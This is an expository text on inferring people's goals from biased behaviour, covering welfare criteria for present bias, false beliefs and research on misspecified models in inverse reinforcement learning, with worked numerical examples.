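Time inconsistency is a difficult case because the preference of the woman who sets out for the café changes at the door of the doughnut shop, although her knowledge of the facts does not. Economists have proposed several criteria for deciding which preference should count.

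In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) argue for the *long-run criterion*, which judges a choice as the person would have judged it in advance, when nothing immediate was at stake. In the quasi-hyperbolic model, this means evaluating the choice with the present-bias factor β set to 1.

In one example, a person can go to the cinema on one of four Saturdays, and the films get better each week, with utilities of 3, 5, 8 and 13. He values any future film at half its utility (a β of 1/2) and doesn't otherwise discount. If he is naive, he skips the first two films because he expects to wait for the best one, but on the third Saturday he prefers 8 now to half of 13, so he goes. If he is sophisticated, he foresees that he would go on the third Saturday, and that on the second he would therefore take 5 over half of 8. So he goes on the first Saturday, taking 3 over half of 5. By the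 long-run criterion, he should have waited for the best film in both cases.

A more cautious criterion counts a choice as a mistake only if the person would prefer the alternative at every point in time. Economists call this a Pareto criterion, because it treats the person at each moment as a separate self and requires all of them to agree. O'Donoghue and Rabin object that it often fails to rank the options when a single self disagrees with all the others. On the first, second and fourth Saturdays, for example, the naive planner would rather see the best film, but on the third he prefers the film he saw, so the criterion does not count his choice as a mistake.

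Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to avoid assumptions about what a person truly wants. In their framework, one option is better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. Otherwise, the framework doesn't rank the two. According to *Preference Identification* (2018), economists disagree about whether preferences guide people's choices or are nothing more than those choices.

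The table applies these criteria to the question of whether each planner made a mistake by not waiting for the best film.

| Criterion | Sophisticated planner, sees the film worth 3 | Naive planner, sees the film worth 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run | mistake | mistake |
| All selves must agree | mistake | undecided |
| Choice-based, counting every choice | undecided | undecided |
| Choice-based, counting only one-off commitments | mistake | undecided |

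If every choice counts, the sophisticated planner can't have made a mistake, because he chose the worst film while the best was still available, so the best doesn't count as better. This leaves very little that an observer could call an error. Suppose a sophisticated planner has a β of 0.95 from one day to the next and almost no other discounting. On day 29 she would take anything worth more than 95 per cent of a benefit due on day 30. Expecting this, on day 28 she would take anything worth more than 95 per cent of that amount, and so on back to today. Under Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, the benefit on day 30 is better than an immediate one only if it is worth about 4.7 times as much.

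Bernheim and Rangel therefore consider a narrower version that counts only decisions in which a person commits to a whole plan at one moment, leaving out those made in stages. The sophisticated planner would never commit to the film worth 3 if he could commit to the best one, so this version counts his choice as a mistake. They prove that, for ordinary decisions about spreading spending over time, it selects the plan the person would commit to at the outset. If the first period is short, the result is close to the long-run criterion. Rasmusen (2012) reports that Gruber and Kőszegi used a similar standard, judging cigarette taxes by the utility of the smoker's first self.

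Bernheim and Rangel also explain why we can't tell from choices alone which moment should count. Some people would trust the choice made from a distance because temptation doesn't distort it, while others would trust the choice made on the spot because people properly appreciate a pleasure only when it is in front of them. Asking the woman which choice should count doesn't resolve this, because she has to answer before she reaches the door, which makes her answer another choice from a distance.

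O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) reviewed the debate in *Present Bias*, when there was still no agreed criterion. They noted that the long-run and Pareto criteria often lead to the same conclusions, and predicted that economists would come to see the long-run criterion as the best single one. They also recommended stating the chosen criterion openly and checking whether the conclusions hold under others.

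An observer who infers that the woman really wants the café has therefore favoured some of her choices over others. If every choice counts, a doughnut at the door and a meal at the café are not comparable for her. The long-run criterion sets β to 1 but keeps the steady discount factor δ. Evans and colleagues go further and compare utilities with no discounting at all. With a δ of 0.96 a year, a benefit of 12 in ten years is worth about 8 today, so taking 10 today instead is sensible by the long-run criterion but a mistake if the observer compares undiscounted utilities.

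### Errors that the facts can settle

False beliefs cause much less disagreement. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice that someone makes while misperceiving her options and that she contradicts when she sees them correctly. They mention American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. This behavior doesn't show that they want to be hit. Similarly, the woman who walked to the closed café would have gone straight to the bakery if someone had told her the café was closed. The woman at the doughnut shop already knows that the café is two steps away, so telling her wouldn't change her choice.

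This test still assumes that informed choices count for more than uninformed ones, which few people would dispute. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* describes a broader standard based on the preferences people would endorse under better conditions, free of errors and failures of self-control. Under this standard people disagree again, because someone has to decide which impulses are failures of self-control.

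Correcting a false belief doesn't always reveal the goal either. The student in the model by Heidhues and colleagues overestimates how much he enjoys parties because he doesn't recognise his own impatience. If a friend corrected this belief, he would go less often, but he would still be impatient.

Bernheim and Rangel try to apply the same test to addiction. They cite neuroscientific evidence that repeated drug use disrupts the brain's system for predicting rewards when cues linked to the drug are present. If so, a smoker who can see a packet of cigarettes is acting on a faulty forecast, and the choices he makes away from such cues are a better guide to what he wants. This is a reason to discount some of his choices regardless of how well a model fits them.

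How a modeller can defend an entry in the catalog depends partly on its formal type:

| Failing | Formal type | What an observer can check it against |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | a probability for each possible state | the actual state of the world |
| Short planning | a changed procedure for working out consequences | the full calculation |
| Discounting | weights on rewards at different times | the person's own conflicting choices |
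| Prejudice | a ranking of options, like any preference | whether the person disowns it |

An observer can describe a false belief without knowing what the person wants, and can then correct it to infer their goal. This doesn't work for a prejudice. Suppose a manager ranks applicants from one school below the rest and wishes she didn't. A formal model represents this ranking the same way as her other preferences. Defining her goal as what remains once her biases are removed, and her biases as departures from her goal, would be circular.

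A model can mistake a preference that someone endorses for an error. If a manager wants to hire the best applicant and also to be loyal to an old friend who has applied, a single reward function has to trade one wish against the other. If the modeller gives loyalty little weight, hiring the friend will look like a bias.

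## What goes wrong when the person's actual bias is not modelled

No list covers every way people depart from their goals. When a person's actual failing is missing from the list, the observer has to explain the person's behaviour by another failing, random error or a different goal. More data can then make the observer more confident in the wrong answer, as with the smoker who wants to quit.

### Ten visits to the second-best café

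Suppose a woman likes café A better than café B but believes A has closed down, so she always goes to B. The observer knows A is open and assumes she knows too. The observer considers only two hypotheses, that A is worth 1 more to her than B or that B is worth 1 more to her than A. The two hypotheses start with even odds, and α is 1.

Under the noisy-rational rule, she goes to B with probability 0.73 if she prefers B and 0.27 if she prefers A. Each visit to B multiplies the odds that she prefers B by e, or about 2.7. After ten visits, the odds are e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1, in favour of the wrong preference.

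The error compounds when the model multiplies the probabilities of the ten visits as if each were an independent choice. If her mistakes were random, ten in a row would be very unlikely for someone who preferred A. But all ten visits come from one false belief, so the later visits add no evidence about her taste beyond the first. Allowing for more randomness doesn't fix this, because random choices would sometimes have taken her to A.

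Now let the observer give a prior probability of 10 per cent to her believing that A is closed, in which case she goes to B whatever she prefers:

| Visits to B | Odds that she prefers B, noise only | Odds that she prefers B, false belief allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 3.8 to 1 |
| 10 | 22,000 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 20 | 485 million to 1 | 1.02 to 1 |

If the model allows for the woman falsely believing that A is closed, the odds that she prefers B rise at first, then fall back towards even as her unbroken run of visits to B makes the false belief more likely. The odds never fall below even, because if she thought A was closed she would go to B with either preference. The observer needs other evidence to learn which she prefers.

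Suppose a friend then tells her that A is open, the observer overhears, and she goes there the next day. The observer who allowed for the false belief now favours A at about 2 to 1. The noise-only observer still favours B at about 8,000 to 1, and would need to see nine more visits to A to return to even odds.

### Wrong goals behind accurate predictions

Steinhardt and Evans give the example of an algorithm that infers a person's goals from key presses on a laptop. If the person keeps forgetting passwords and resetting them, the algorithm might infer that the person wants to reset passwords. This kind of forgetting is hard to include in a catalog of biases because people forget some strings of characters and not others. A rule that erases every memory with the same probability, like the one Zhu and colleagues used, would miss that pattern.

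The observer can also be wrong about what the person is able to do. If the observer thinks she could have taken an action that was impossible for her, she will seem to have a strong wish to avoid it. Even deciding what counts as an action requires judgement. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Whether the blow reflects the pilot's values is contentious, and an algorithm that uses a ready-made program to label the actions in the video already has an answer built in.

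A wrong model of a person's goals may still predict her behaviour well. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks she simply enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. An observer who understands the goal, and exactly how the work leads to it, is right every day. But if this second observer makes small mistakes about the plan and mispredicts two of the days, the wrong explanation predicts her behaviour more accurately.

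The same can happen when the observer scores each model by the probabilities it gave to what she did. Suppose the wrong model gives a probability of 0.99 to each of the 99 days of work and 0.01 to what she does on day 100. Its total log score is 99 × ln 0.99 + ln 0.01, or about −5.6. If the right model gives each day's actual behaviour a probability of 0.94, its score is lower, at 100 × ln 0.94, or about −6.2. With a probability of 0.95, its score would be higher than the wrong model's. A minor flaw in the right model can therefore lead an assistant to find her more boring tasks instead of helping her towards her goal.

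One could object that a model that represented the person's goal would predict the details of their work better, because someone working towards a goal works differently from someone who enjoys the task. Steinhardt and Evans consider this reasonable, but point to a similar expectation that failed. Linguistic theory describes sentences as trees, yet language models with built-in tree structure predicted the next word less well than models that treated text as little more than a sequence.

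The available data make the problem worse. Internet services mostly have short records of many people, and a record of one day chosen at random from the 100 would have a 99% chance of missing day 100. Longer records have systematic gaps. A service may log every evening a student spends reading course notes but not the exam she passes or the internship she gets as a result.

### Simulated people with known goals

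Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how far off the inferred goal is by using simulated people, whose goals and biases they could set. They created each bias by changing one part of the planning formula:

- *The choice of action*: random error, as in the noisy-rational model.
- *Beliefs about what actions do*: an illusion of control, in which the person misjudges how random the outcomes are, and optimism or pessimism.
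- *The reward itself*: a distortion in which losses can weigh more than gains.
- *How rewards add up*: attention to the most intense moment instead of the total.
- *The future*: a low discount factor, a fixed planning horizon, and a form of hyperbolic discounting.

Their hyperbolic formula divides by 1 + k times the future value instead of 1 + k times the delay, so the results for it may not apply to the curve that Evans and colleagues use.

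The main tests used 20 randomly generated environments with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The observer saw up to 30 actions and calculated the exact posterior. The score was the *log loss*, the average of −ln(probability given to the true reward), so lower is better. An observer that learned nothing would give all 64 rewards the same probability and score ln 64, or 4.16.

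In some cases, an observer who treated a biased person as noisy-rational would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep the prior. To do worse than the prior on this measure, an observer has to become confident in wrong answers, as the observer of the two cafés did. In a small grid example, a person who plans at most four steps ahead goes to a reward near the bottom because it is the only one she can see. An observer who models only noise concludes that this reward can't be worth much less to her than the one at the top, which she never considered.

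The noise-only observer was at a disadvantage in the test because Chan and colleagues fixed its assumed noise at α = 10, a setting at which even small mistakes are unlikely. An observer that also inferred the noise level might have been less confident and scored better, though it could not have learned the direction of the bias.

An observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength in many cases made much better inferences than one who assumed only noise. Even an observer who confused two kinds of short-sightedness, assuming a low discount factor when the person had a fixed planning horizon or the reverse, did better than one who assumed only noise.

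### When a bias reveals more than good planning

Chan and colleagues found that an observer with the right model of a bias could infer the goal better from biased behaviour than from perfect planning. This held for at least one strength of every bias except the distorted reward. With 30 actions, moderate optimism gave the best results. The illusion-of-control model came second, at a setting where people believe they have less control than they do. This ranking compares the biases at their best strengths. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse.

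A bias helps an observer infer people's goals when it makes people with different goals behave differently. In the grid, a perfect planner takes a detour around a hole to reach the larger reward, whether the smaller one is worth 0 or 1. A person who looks five steps ahead takes the smaller reward if it is worth anything, so an observer can tell from her route whether it has any value. Similarly, the naive planner who joined the gym and then went home revealed more about the benefit of exercise than a planner who stayed at home.

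The same thing happened with simulated drivers merging into a lane between two cars. The observer had to tell apart four reward functions that differed in how much the driver cared about speed. The table gives results for this exact-style inference and for a faster method that estimates a single reward function. The exact-style results are log losses converted into typical probabilities.

| Driver's planning horizon | Log loss | Typical probability given to the true reward | Similarity of the estimated reward to the true one |
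|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.50 | 0.999 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.44 | 0.940 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.25 | 0.350 |

With four candidates, a probability of 0.25 is no better than guessing. Drivers who looked seven steps ahead merged in much the same way regardless of how much they cared about speed, but those with shorter horizons went off the road to overtake if they cared about speed enough. The similarity figures make the faster method look better than it is, because the researchers started its search from the true reward.

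Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. That would help only if the robot's model of them accounted for the short-sightedness. A short horizon can also hide a goal, as when the three-step planner took the small reward no matter how much the later reward was worth.

### A dieter in two minds

Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, tested a person whose failing is an inner conflict. An impulsive system values a donut at 1 and a kale smoothie at 0, while a deliberate system values the donut at −1 and the kale at 1. The deliberate system makes the choices, but it pays a price for overruling the other:

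value of an action = deliberate reward − ψ × (impulsive system's best reward − its reward from this action)

If both snacks are in front of her, the kale is worth 1 − ψ and the donut −1, so she eats the kale only if ψ is at most 2. If she chooses today what to eat tomorrow, the impulsive system resists less because it discounts the donut more steeply than the deliberate system does. With discount factors of 0.6 for the impulsive system and 0.99 for the deliberate one, she chooses kale if ψ is at most 3.3. Someone with a ψ of 3 will therefore eat a donut today but order kale for tomorrow.

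Peysakhovich placed simulated dieters with a ψ of 5 on a grid containing one donut and one kale smoothie. Dieters who started in a distant corner walked around the donut to reach the smoothie, but those who started close to the donut ate it. The observer received 50 paths from every starting square and knew the true discount factors. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning still inferred that the dieters liked donuts, because only a positive reward could explain why they ate the nearby one. An assistant that used this inference to choose between giving such a person a donut or nothing would give her the donut, which her deliberate system values at −1.

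This counts as an error only if the deliberate system's reward is the person's true goal, as Peysakhovich assumes. Under that assumption, an observer with the correct two-system model inferred the goal well, learning that only the impulsive system liked donuts.

The two-system model has a naive and a sophisticated version. In the naive version, the impulsive system expects to get its way from the next step onwards, so it resists every step away from the donut. In the sophisticated version, the impulsive system foresees what the person will really do. When Peysakhovich applied the naive model to sophisticated dieters, it got their preferences wrong, just as the ordinary method had. The sophisticated model, applied to naive dieters, got the order of preferences right. Modelling nearly the right bias can therefore be as bad as modelling none, and it is hard to predict when it will be.

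### Which errors the noisy-rational model tolerates

Simulations cover only the cases that someone tries. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out mathematically which errors a behavioural model can tolerate. Let g be the rule that really turns the person's reward function into behaviour and f the rule that the observer assumes. With unlimited data, the observer settles on some reward function R′ for which

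f(R′) = g(true reward function)

The assumed rule f is *robust* to the real rule g if every R′ that satisfies this equation is equivalent to the true reward function. The definition also requires that f would lead to an equivalent reward if f were correct, and that the person never does anything that f rules out. "Equivalent" can mean that the two reward functions have the same best policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

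A model of perfect planning tolerates no error in either sense. The noisy-rational model tolerates much more error in the weak sense. It still finds the best policies if, in every state, the person takes the best actions most often and every other action at least occasionally, even if her errors don't follow the exponential formula. In the strong sense, it tolerates only a wrong value of α.

Suppose a person eats at her favourite café 50 per cent of the time, her second favourite 20 per cent and her third favourite 30 per cent, perhaps because the third is on her way home. An observer that models her as noisily rational would correctly infer her favourite but rank the third café above the second. If her favourite closed, an assistant relying on this inference would take her to the third café instead of the second.

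The weak condition also separates harmless biases from harmful ones. A bias leaves the inferred favourite unchanged if the best action is still the most frequent, but can change it if another action becomes more frequent. The smoker who wants to quit smokes on nine days out of ten, so his most frequent action is the worse one, and the woman who thinks café A is closed always takes the worse option.

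### A discount factor of 0.90 instead of 0.91

The results are much more pessimistic when the observer is wrong about the discount factor or about what actions do. Skalse and Abate show that almost any natural behavioural model then loses its guarantee, even in the weak sense. This happens because of potential shaping, which adds a bonus for entering a state and a larger deduction for leaving it. The two cancel out at only one discount factor.

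Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.90, but the person's real one is 0.91. One reward function that fits her behaviour adds a bonus of 900 for reaching a street corner and a deduction of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. Valued at 0.90 from one step before the corner, the two cancel (900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0), so the observer has no reason to reject this reward function. At 0.91 the total is 900 − 0.91 × 1,000 = −10, which implies an aversion to the corner that she doesn't have. Larger numbers can make this false aversion as strong as we like, and reversing the signs turns it into an attraction.

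A wrong transition function causes the same problem by shifting probability between outcomes. If the observer thinks a short cut leads to a park half the time and to a building site the other half, rewards of 10,000 for the park and −10,000 for the site cancel out. If the park's real probability is 0.51, the same rewards give the short cut an expected value of 200.

Skalse and Abate expected in 2023 that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to a similar reward function. They checked this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), replacing the yes-or-no test with a distance between reward functions. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. They proved that any error in the discount factor, however small, makes it impossible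 to guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true reward functions, except in environments where actions have no effect. The same holds for any error in the transition function.

They also considered an observer whose assumed rule always predicts nearly the right probabilities. If behaviour changes smoothly with the reward under that rule, as it does under the noisy-rational one, the observer can still infer the complete reverse of the person's preferences. For example, a person with α = 1 who values A at 0.01 more than B chooses A 50.25 per cent of the time. With the opposite preference she would choose it 49.75 per cent of the time, so an error of half a percentage point is enough for the observer to infer the wrong preference.

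That reversal would hardly matter, because she barely cares which option she gets. But if she were much more erratic, with an α of 0.01, the same choice frequencies would reflect a reward difference of 1, and the error would be a hundred times worse for her. The distance doesn't reflect how much an error matters to her, because it rescales every reward function to the same size.

These are all worst-case results, so a single misleading reward function is enough to break a guarantee. Skalse and Abate point out that an observer may avoid the problem if they can rule out such reward functions in advance without also ruling out the true one.

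### When the error stays proportionate

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, but they also began with a bad case. Their observer picks the single reward function that makes the observed actions most likely. For any set of observations in a task with continuous actions, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the observer assumes, and for whom the observed actions are the most likely ones. Yet the squared distance between this person's true reward and the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

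Hong and colleagues give the example of a person who sets a dial between 0 and 1. She likes settings near 0, but a bias makes her greatly overvalue a tiny range around 1. The range is so narrow that the bias hardly changes her overall behaviour. An observer who happens to see her choose 1 will infer that she likes high settings. They consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias would have to affect exactly the choice the observer happens to see, and she would almost never have to choose the settings just beside it.

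They then prove that the error stays in proportion under certain conditions. The measure of how wrong the behavioural model is, called the *KL divergence*, is the average of ln(real probability / assumed probability) over the actions the person takes. Their bound is

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The number c comes from a condition called *strong log-concavity*, which requires the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward, to curve downwards everywhere by at least c. Roughly, once raising the reward has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Both the real and the assumed rule must meet this condition.

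To illustrate the bound, suppose A is worth D more to someone than B, where D lies between −2 and 2, and a habit adds a constant pull of 0.5 towards A. If D is really 1, she chooses A with probability 0.82, while a noisy-rational model with α = 1 predicts 0.73. An observer using that model infers a D of 1.5, a squared error of 0.25. The divergence is 0.021 and c is about 0.07, so the theorem allows a squared error of up to 0.59. Halving the pull would halve the error in D but reduce the divergence to about a quarter. Because the bound applies to the squared error, the divergence has to fall to about a quarter to halve the limit on the error.

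The bound can be too loose to be useful. If D could be anything from −5 to 5, the multiplier 2/c would rise from 29 to nearly 500, because it is hard to infer the exact size of a preference from choices that are almost certain. Hong and colleagues also give an upper limit on the divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed factor of 0.98 and a real one of 0.97, that limit is 133, compared with the 0.021 that the habit caused. The limit guarantees that the error disappears as the assumed factor approaches the real one, but it is of little use for errors of a realistic size.

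Natural behaviour can also violate the condition. In a 3-by-3 grid that Hong and colleagues describe, going up is the best move when the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

The simulations were more encouraging than the bound. Simulated people on a grid had to choose between a safe reward of 1 nearby and a reward of 3 that was harder to reach. Some underestimated the 30 per cent chance of slipping in the wrong direction, while others discounted future rewards too steeply. The error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the mismatch between assumed and actual behaviour, which predicted the error better than the size of the bias did. The results were similar in a version of Lunar Lander where the observer had to infer where the player wanted to land, whether the simulated player misjudged the thrusters or was still learning the game.

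They also collected play from ten people, who tended to crash because they didn't allow properly for gravity. They trained a program to imitate this play and used it as the demonstrator. As they moved the observer's model step by step from near-perfect play to the imitated human play, the error in the inferred landing place shrank.

This experiment is unusual because it tests human mistakes where the goal is known. However, the researchers improved the observer's model by mixing in more and more of the correct model, so every part of it improved at once. Adding one bias to a catalog corrects one part and leaves the rest wrong, and the experiment doesn't show that such a partial correction always helps.

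### How the pessimistic and reassuring results fit together

The theorems are compatible because they cover different sets of possible goals. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, including those with enormous bonuses for reaching a street corner. Hong and colleagues assume that the right model would identify a single goal, and in their experiments only one number is unknown, such as the player's intended landing position.

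Suppose the observer again assumes a discount factor of 0.90 when the real one is 0.91, but knows that only lunches carry reward and has to infer just the value of a café meal two steps away. The estimate is too high by a factor of (0.91/0.90)², or about 2 per cent. The mistake is harmless here, although in the earlier case it could create any imaginary aversion. If the reward is 50 steps away, the estimate is 74 per cent too high, so inferences about long-term goals remain unreliable even in this simple setting.

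Skalse and Abate object to how Hong and colleagues measure the error. Hong and colleagues compare the parameters of two reward functions, but two reward functions can have similar parameters and still rank every policy in opposite orders. For instance, rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for A differ by only 0.02, but one rewards A and the other penalises it. The objection is serious for reward functions with many parts. It is weaker for the location of a landing pad, where a small error means landing slightly to one side.

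Neither set of results makes it harmless to leave the false belief out of the model. The observer of the two cafés considered only two reward functions, so there were no strange ones to rule out. The reassuring theorem doesn't apply either, because the woman would go to B whatever she preferred, so even an observer with the right model couldn't infer her preference from those visits. Restricting the possible goals therefore protects an observer whose model is slightly wrong, but not one whose model leaves out the main cause of the behaviour.

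### Whether a wrong catalog is worse than plain noise

If every catalog of biases is incomplete, an observer might prefer to assume that the person makes only random errors rather than guess at their biases. Whether this is safer depends on the direction of the guessed bias.

Suppose a woman can have a doughnut now, worth 5 to her, or a café meal two steps later. She takes the doughnut 73 per cent of the time, so at α = 1 the meal feels worth 1 less than the doughnut, or 4, when she chooses. An observer who knows the doughnut's value and assumes hyperbolic discounting of strength k will infer that the meal is worth 4 × (1 + 2k). The table compares this estimate with the meal's true value for two women who behave this way, one who doesn't discount and one who discounts with k = 1.

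| Observer assumes | Inferred value of the meal | If she doesn't discount (true value 4) | If her k is 1 (true value 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 4 | correct | wrong favourite |
| k = 0.5 | 8 | wrong favourite | right favourite, value too low |
| k = 1 | 12 | wrong favourite | correct |
| k = 2 | 20 | wrong favourite | right favourite, value too high |

For the woman who discounts, assuming any k above 1/8 identifies the right favourite, which fits Chan and colleagues' finding that assuming the right type of bias often helps even when the assumed strength is wrong. For the woman who likes doughnuts, the same assumption is worse than assuming only noise, because it would lead an assistant to keep her away from the lunch she wants. Assuming only noise also means guessing that the person has no bias, and for the discounter that is the worst guess in the table.

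A safer catalog of biases would include "no bias", as the one by Evans and colleagues does, so that the observer stays uncertain about which of the two women it is watching. But if the person's actual bias is missing from the catalog, the observer can still mistake it for one that is listed.

An observer that assumes the wrong bias can sometimes still infer the right goal. Suppose a woman prefers a café to a doughnut shop but thinks the café is closed, so she buys doughnuts. An observer that models temptation but not false beliefs may conclude that she prefers the café and keeps giving in to temptation. An assistant acting on this conclusion would plan her a route that avoids the doughnut shop, when she only needed to be told that the café was open.

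## Detecting missing biases and learning them from data

The observer that mistook the woman's false belief for temptation could have avoided the error by detecting that its catalog of biases didn't include false beliefs, or by learning this bias from her behaviour without anyone specifying it in advance. Researchers have tried both, and the main obstacle each time is that a wrong account of a person can fit her behaviour as well as the right one.

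### Checking predictions in new circumstances

In a predictive check, the observer fits its model to part of the behaviour and tests the model's predictions on the rest. For the woman who always goes to café B because she believes café A has closed, the observer might assume that B is worth 1 more to her than A. The noisy-rational rule with α = 1 then predicts that she will choose B on 73 per cent of visits. Ten visits to B in a row would have a probability of about 4 per cent, and twenty in a row about 0.2 per cent, so a mild preference with random errors is a poor explanation for such consistent behaviour.

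But the observer usually doesn't know how strong her preference is. If B could be worth 5 more to her than A, ten visits in a row to B have a probability of 94 per cent, so the observer can explain them by inferring an even stronger wrong preference. More lunches in the same circumstances won't reveal the mistake, but a change in circumstances will. If a friend tells her that A is open and she goes there the next day, the model has predicted badly, because it gave that choice a probability of less than 1 per cent.

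The observer can also infer the reward function separately in each environment and compare the results. Suppose someone who discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 chooses between a pastry worth 3 now and a café meal worth 12 later. An observer who ignores discounting will infer that the meal is worth 12 when it is available immediately, 4 when it is two steps away and 2 when it is five steps away. Exponential discounting can't explain all three values, because the two-step delay requires a factor of 0.58 per step and the five-step delay a factor of 0.70. Hyperbolic discounting fits all three, which suggests that it is what the observer's model is missing.

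This check assumes her tastes stay the same. It also misses any bias that distorts her choices in the same way in every environment. If the smoker smokes at home, at work and in the pub, the observer infers the same wrong goal in all three places.

The clearest sign that an observer's model of a person is wrong is an action that the model rules out. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, consider such an action a good reason for a robot to fall back on a safe default behaviour. But often no such action occurs. In their example, a shopper notices only the more expensive of two packets of peanuts, because of its flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot whose model assumes she compared both packets infers that she likes flashy packaging and paying more for fewer peanuts. The model allows for her buying that packet, so the purchase doesn't reveal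 the error.

The robot's uncertainty isn't a reliable warning either. In simulations by Freedman and colleagues, robots that assumed people had fewer options than they really had tended to be overconfident about the goal, while robots that assumed people had more tended to be underconfident.

### When no goal explains the behaviour

Most observers fix the noise parameter α in advance. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) infers it together with the goal and uses it to measure how well the robot's model fits the person. If the right goal is among the robot's candidates, it should explain the person's behaviour with little noise. If every candidate needs a lot of noise, the model is probably missing something.

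In their example, a person guides a robot arm to show it how to move a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot considers three things she might care about: moving efficiently, keeping the cup close to the table and keeping it away from a laptop. A goal is a set of weights on these three, and the robot assumes that

P(movement | weights, α) ∝ exp(−α × cost of the movement under those weights)

Doubling all the weights and halving α would leave the predictions unchanged, so the weights need a fixed overall size before α means anything. The robot drew these conclusions from three demonstrations:

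| Demonstration | Inferred weights | Inferred α |
|---|---|---|
| Computed movement that keeps the cup close to the table | correct | highest available |
| A real person's movement with the same aim | correct, but less certain | moderately high |
| Computed movement that keeps the cup away from the person's body | spread almost evenly over all the options | lowest available |

The third demonstration was perfect for its purpose, but the robot's model did not include distance from the person. Bobu and colleagues propose that the robot flag a problem when the most probable α is below some threshold for every goal. It can then ask what the person meant, or ignore her push if she is correcting its arm during a task. Even without this check, a low α limits the damage, because at α = 0 every goal predicts the behaviour equally well and the robot keeps its prior.

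The method was designed to detect missing goals, but a missing bias can also trigger the flag. To an observer who models only noise, the naive planner who passes the turning to one doughnut shop and stops at another seems erratic, whichever lunch the observer thinks she wants. The observer can't tell from a low α whether the model is missing a goal or a bias, or whether the planner really is erratic.

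The smoker doesn't trigger the flag. Suppose the difference in value between smoking and abstaining is fixed at 1, in either direction. If he prefers smoking, an α of 2.2 exactly fits his smoking on nine days out of ten. If he prefers abstaining, the best α is 0. Because the first goal fits his behaviour well, the observer confidently but wrongly infers that he prefers smoking. The method therefore detects failings that make behaviour look inefficient for every goal, but misses those that make it look like the efficient pursuit of another goal.

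Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can sometimes explain a person's behaviour fairly well with the wrong goal and mistake the behaviour that goal doesn't explain for slight noise. They expect this to happen more often as the robot considers more goals. They propose collecting more varied behaviour until no single goal fits all of it, but leave open how a robot should ask for it.

### The student who writes all night

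An observer that detects a missing bias still has to find out which bias it is. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline. She expects it to take two weeks, but she writes late into the night and still misses the deadline. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. An observer that assumes her errors are only random noise can't tell whether she underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. If the observer assumes hyperbolic discounting instead, it might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing, and an assistant acting on that inference could delete her draft so that she can write it again.

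Shah and colleagues tested whether an observer could avoid such guesses by learning the person's whole way of planning from data. Behaviour alone can't determine how much of it is due to the planner and how much to the reward function, so they replaced the bias catalog with other assumptions. They always assumed that the person plans the same way in similar environments. They also assumed either that the observer knows the reward function in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

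They represented the planner with a *value iteration network*, a neural network that imitates a standard planning algorithm. The algorithm gives every square of a map a provisional value and repeatedly updates it from the values of the squares the person could reach next, so the effect of a reward spreads outwards one step at a time. Training can change how this effect spreads in the network, which lets the network learn to plan like someone who looks only a few steps ahead or misjudges the chance of slipping. The network is also differentiable, which means the observer can calculate how a small change in the planner or the reward function would change the predicted behaviour, and adjust either one to improve the fit.

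When some rewards are known, the method has two steps:

1. It holds the known rewards fixed and adjusts the planner until the network reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour.
2. It freezes the planner and adjusts the unknown rewards until the network reproduces the behaviour in the remaining tasks.

Reddy and colleagues used the same order to learn what people believe their actions do. When no rewards are known, the method has to start from the assumption of near-optimality:

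1. It trains the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent.
2. It uses this planner to make a first estimate of the demonstrator's rewards.
3. It adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator's behaviour.

The third step does not force the planner to stay near its starting point. In a 2020 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Shah said this was simply the first approach he had tried. He agreed that penalising the planner for moving away from optimal planning might give better control.

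### How well learned planners recovered the reward

Shah and colleagues simulated naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, planners with a short horizon, and planners who were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. They also simulated an unbiased planner and a noisy version of each of the six. Each planner moved around random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. The observer was given 8,000 policies and, in the version with known rewards, the reward functions for 7,000 of them.

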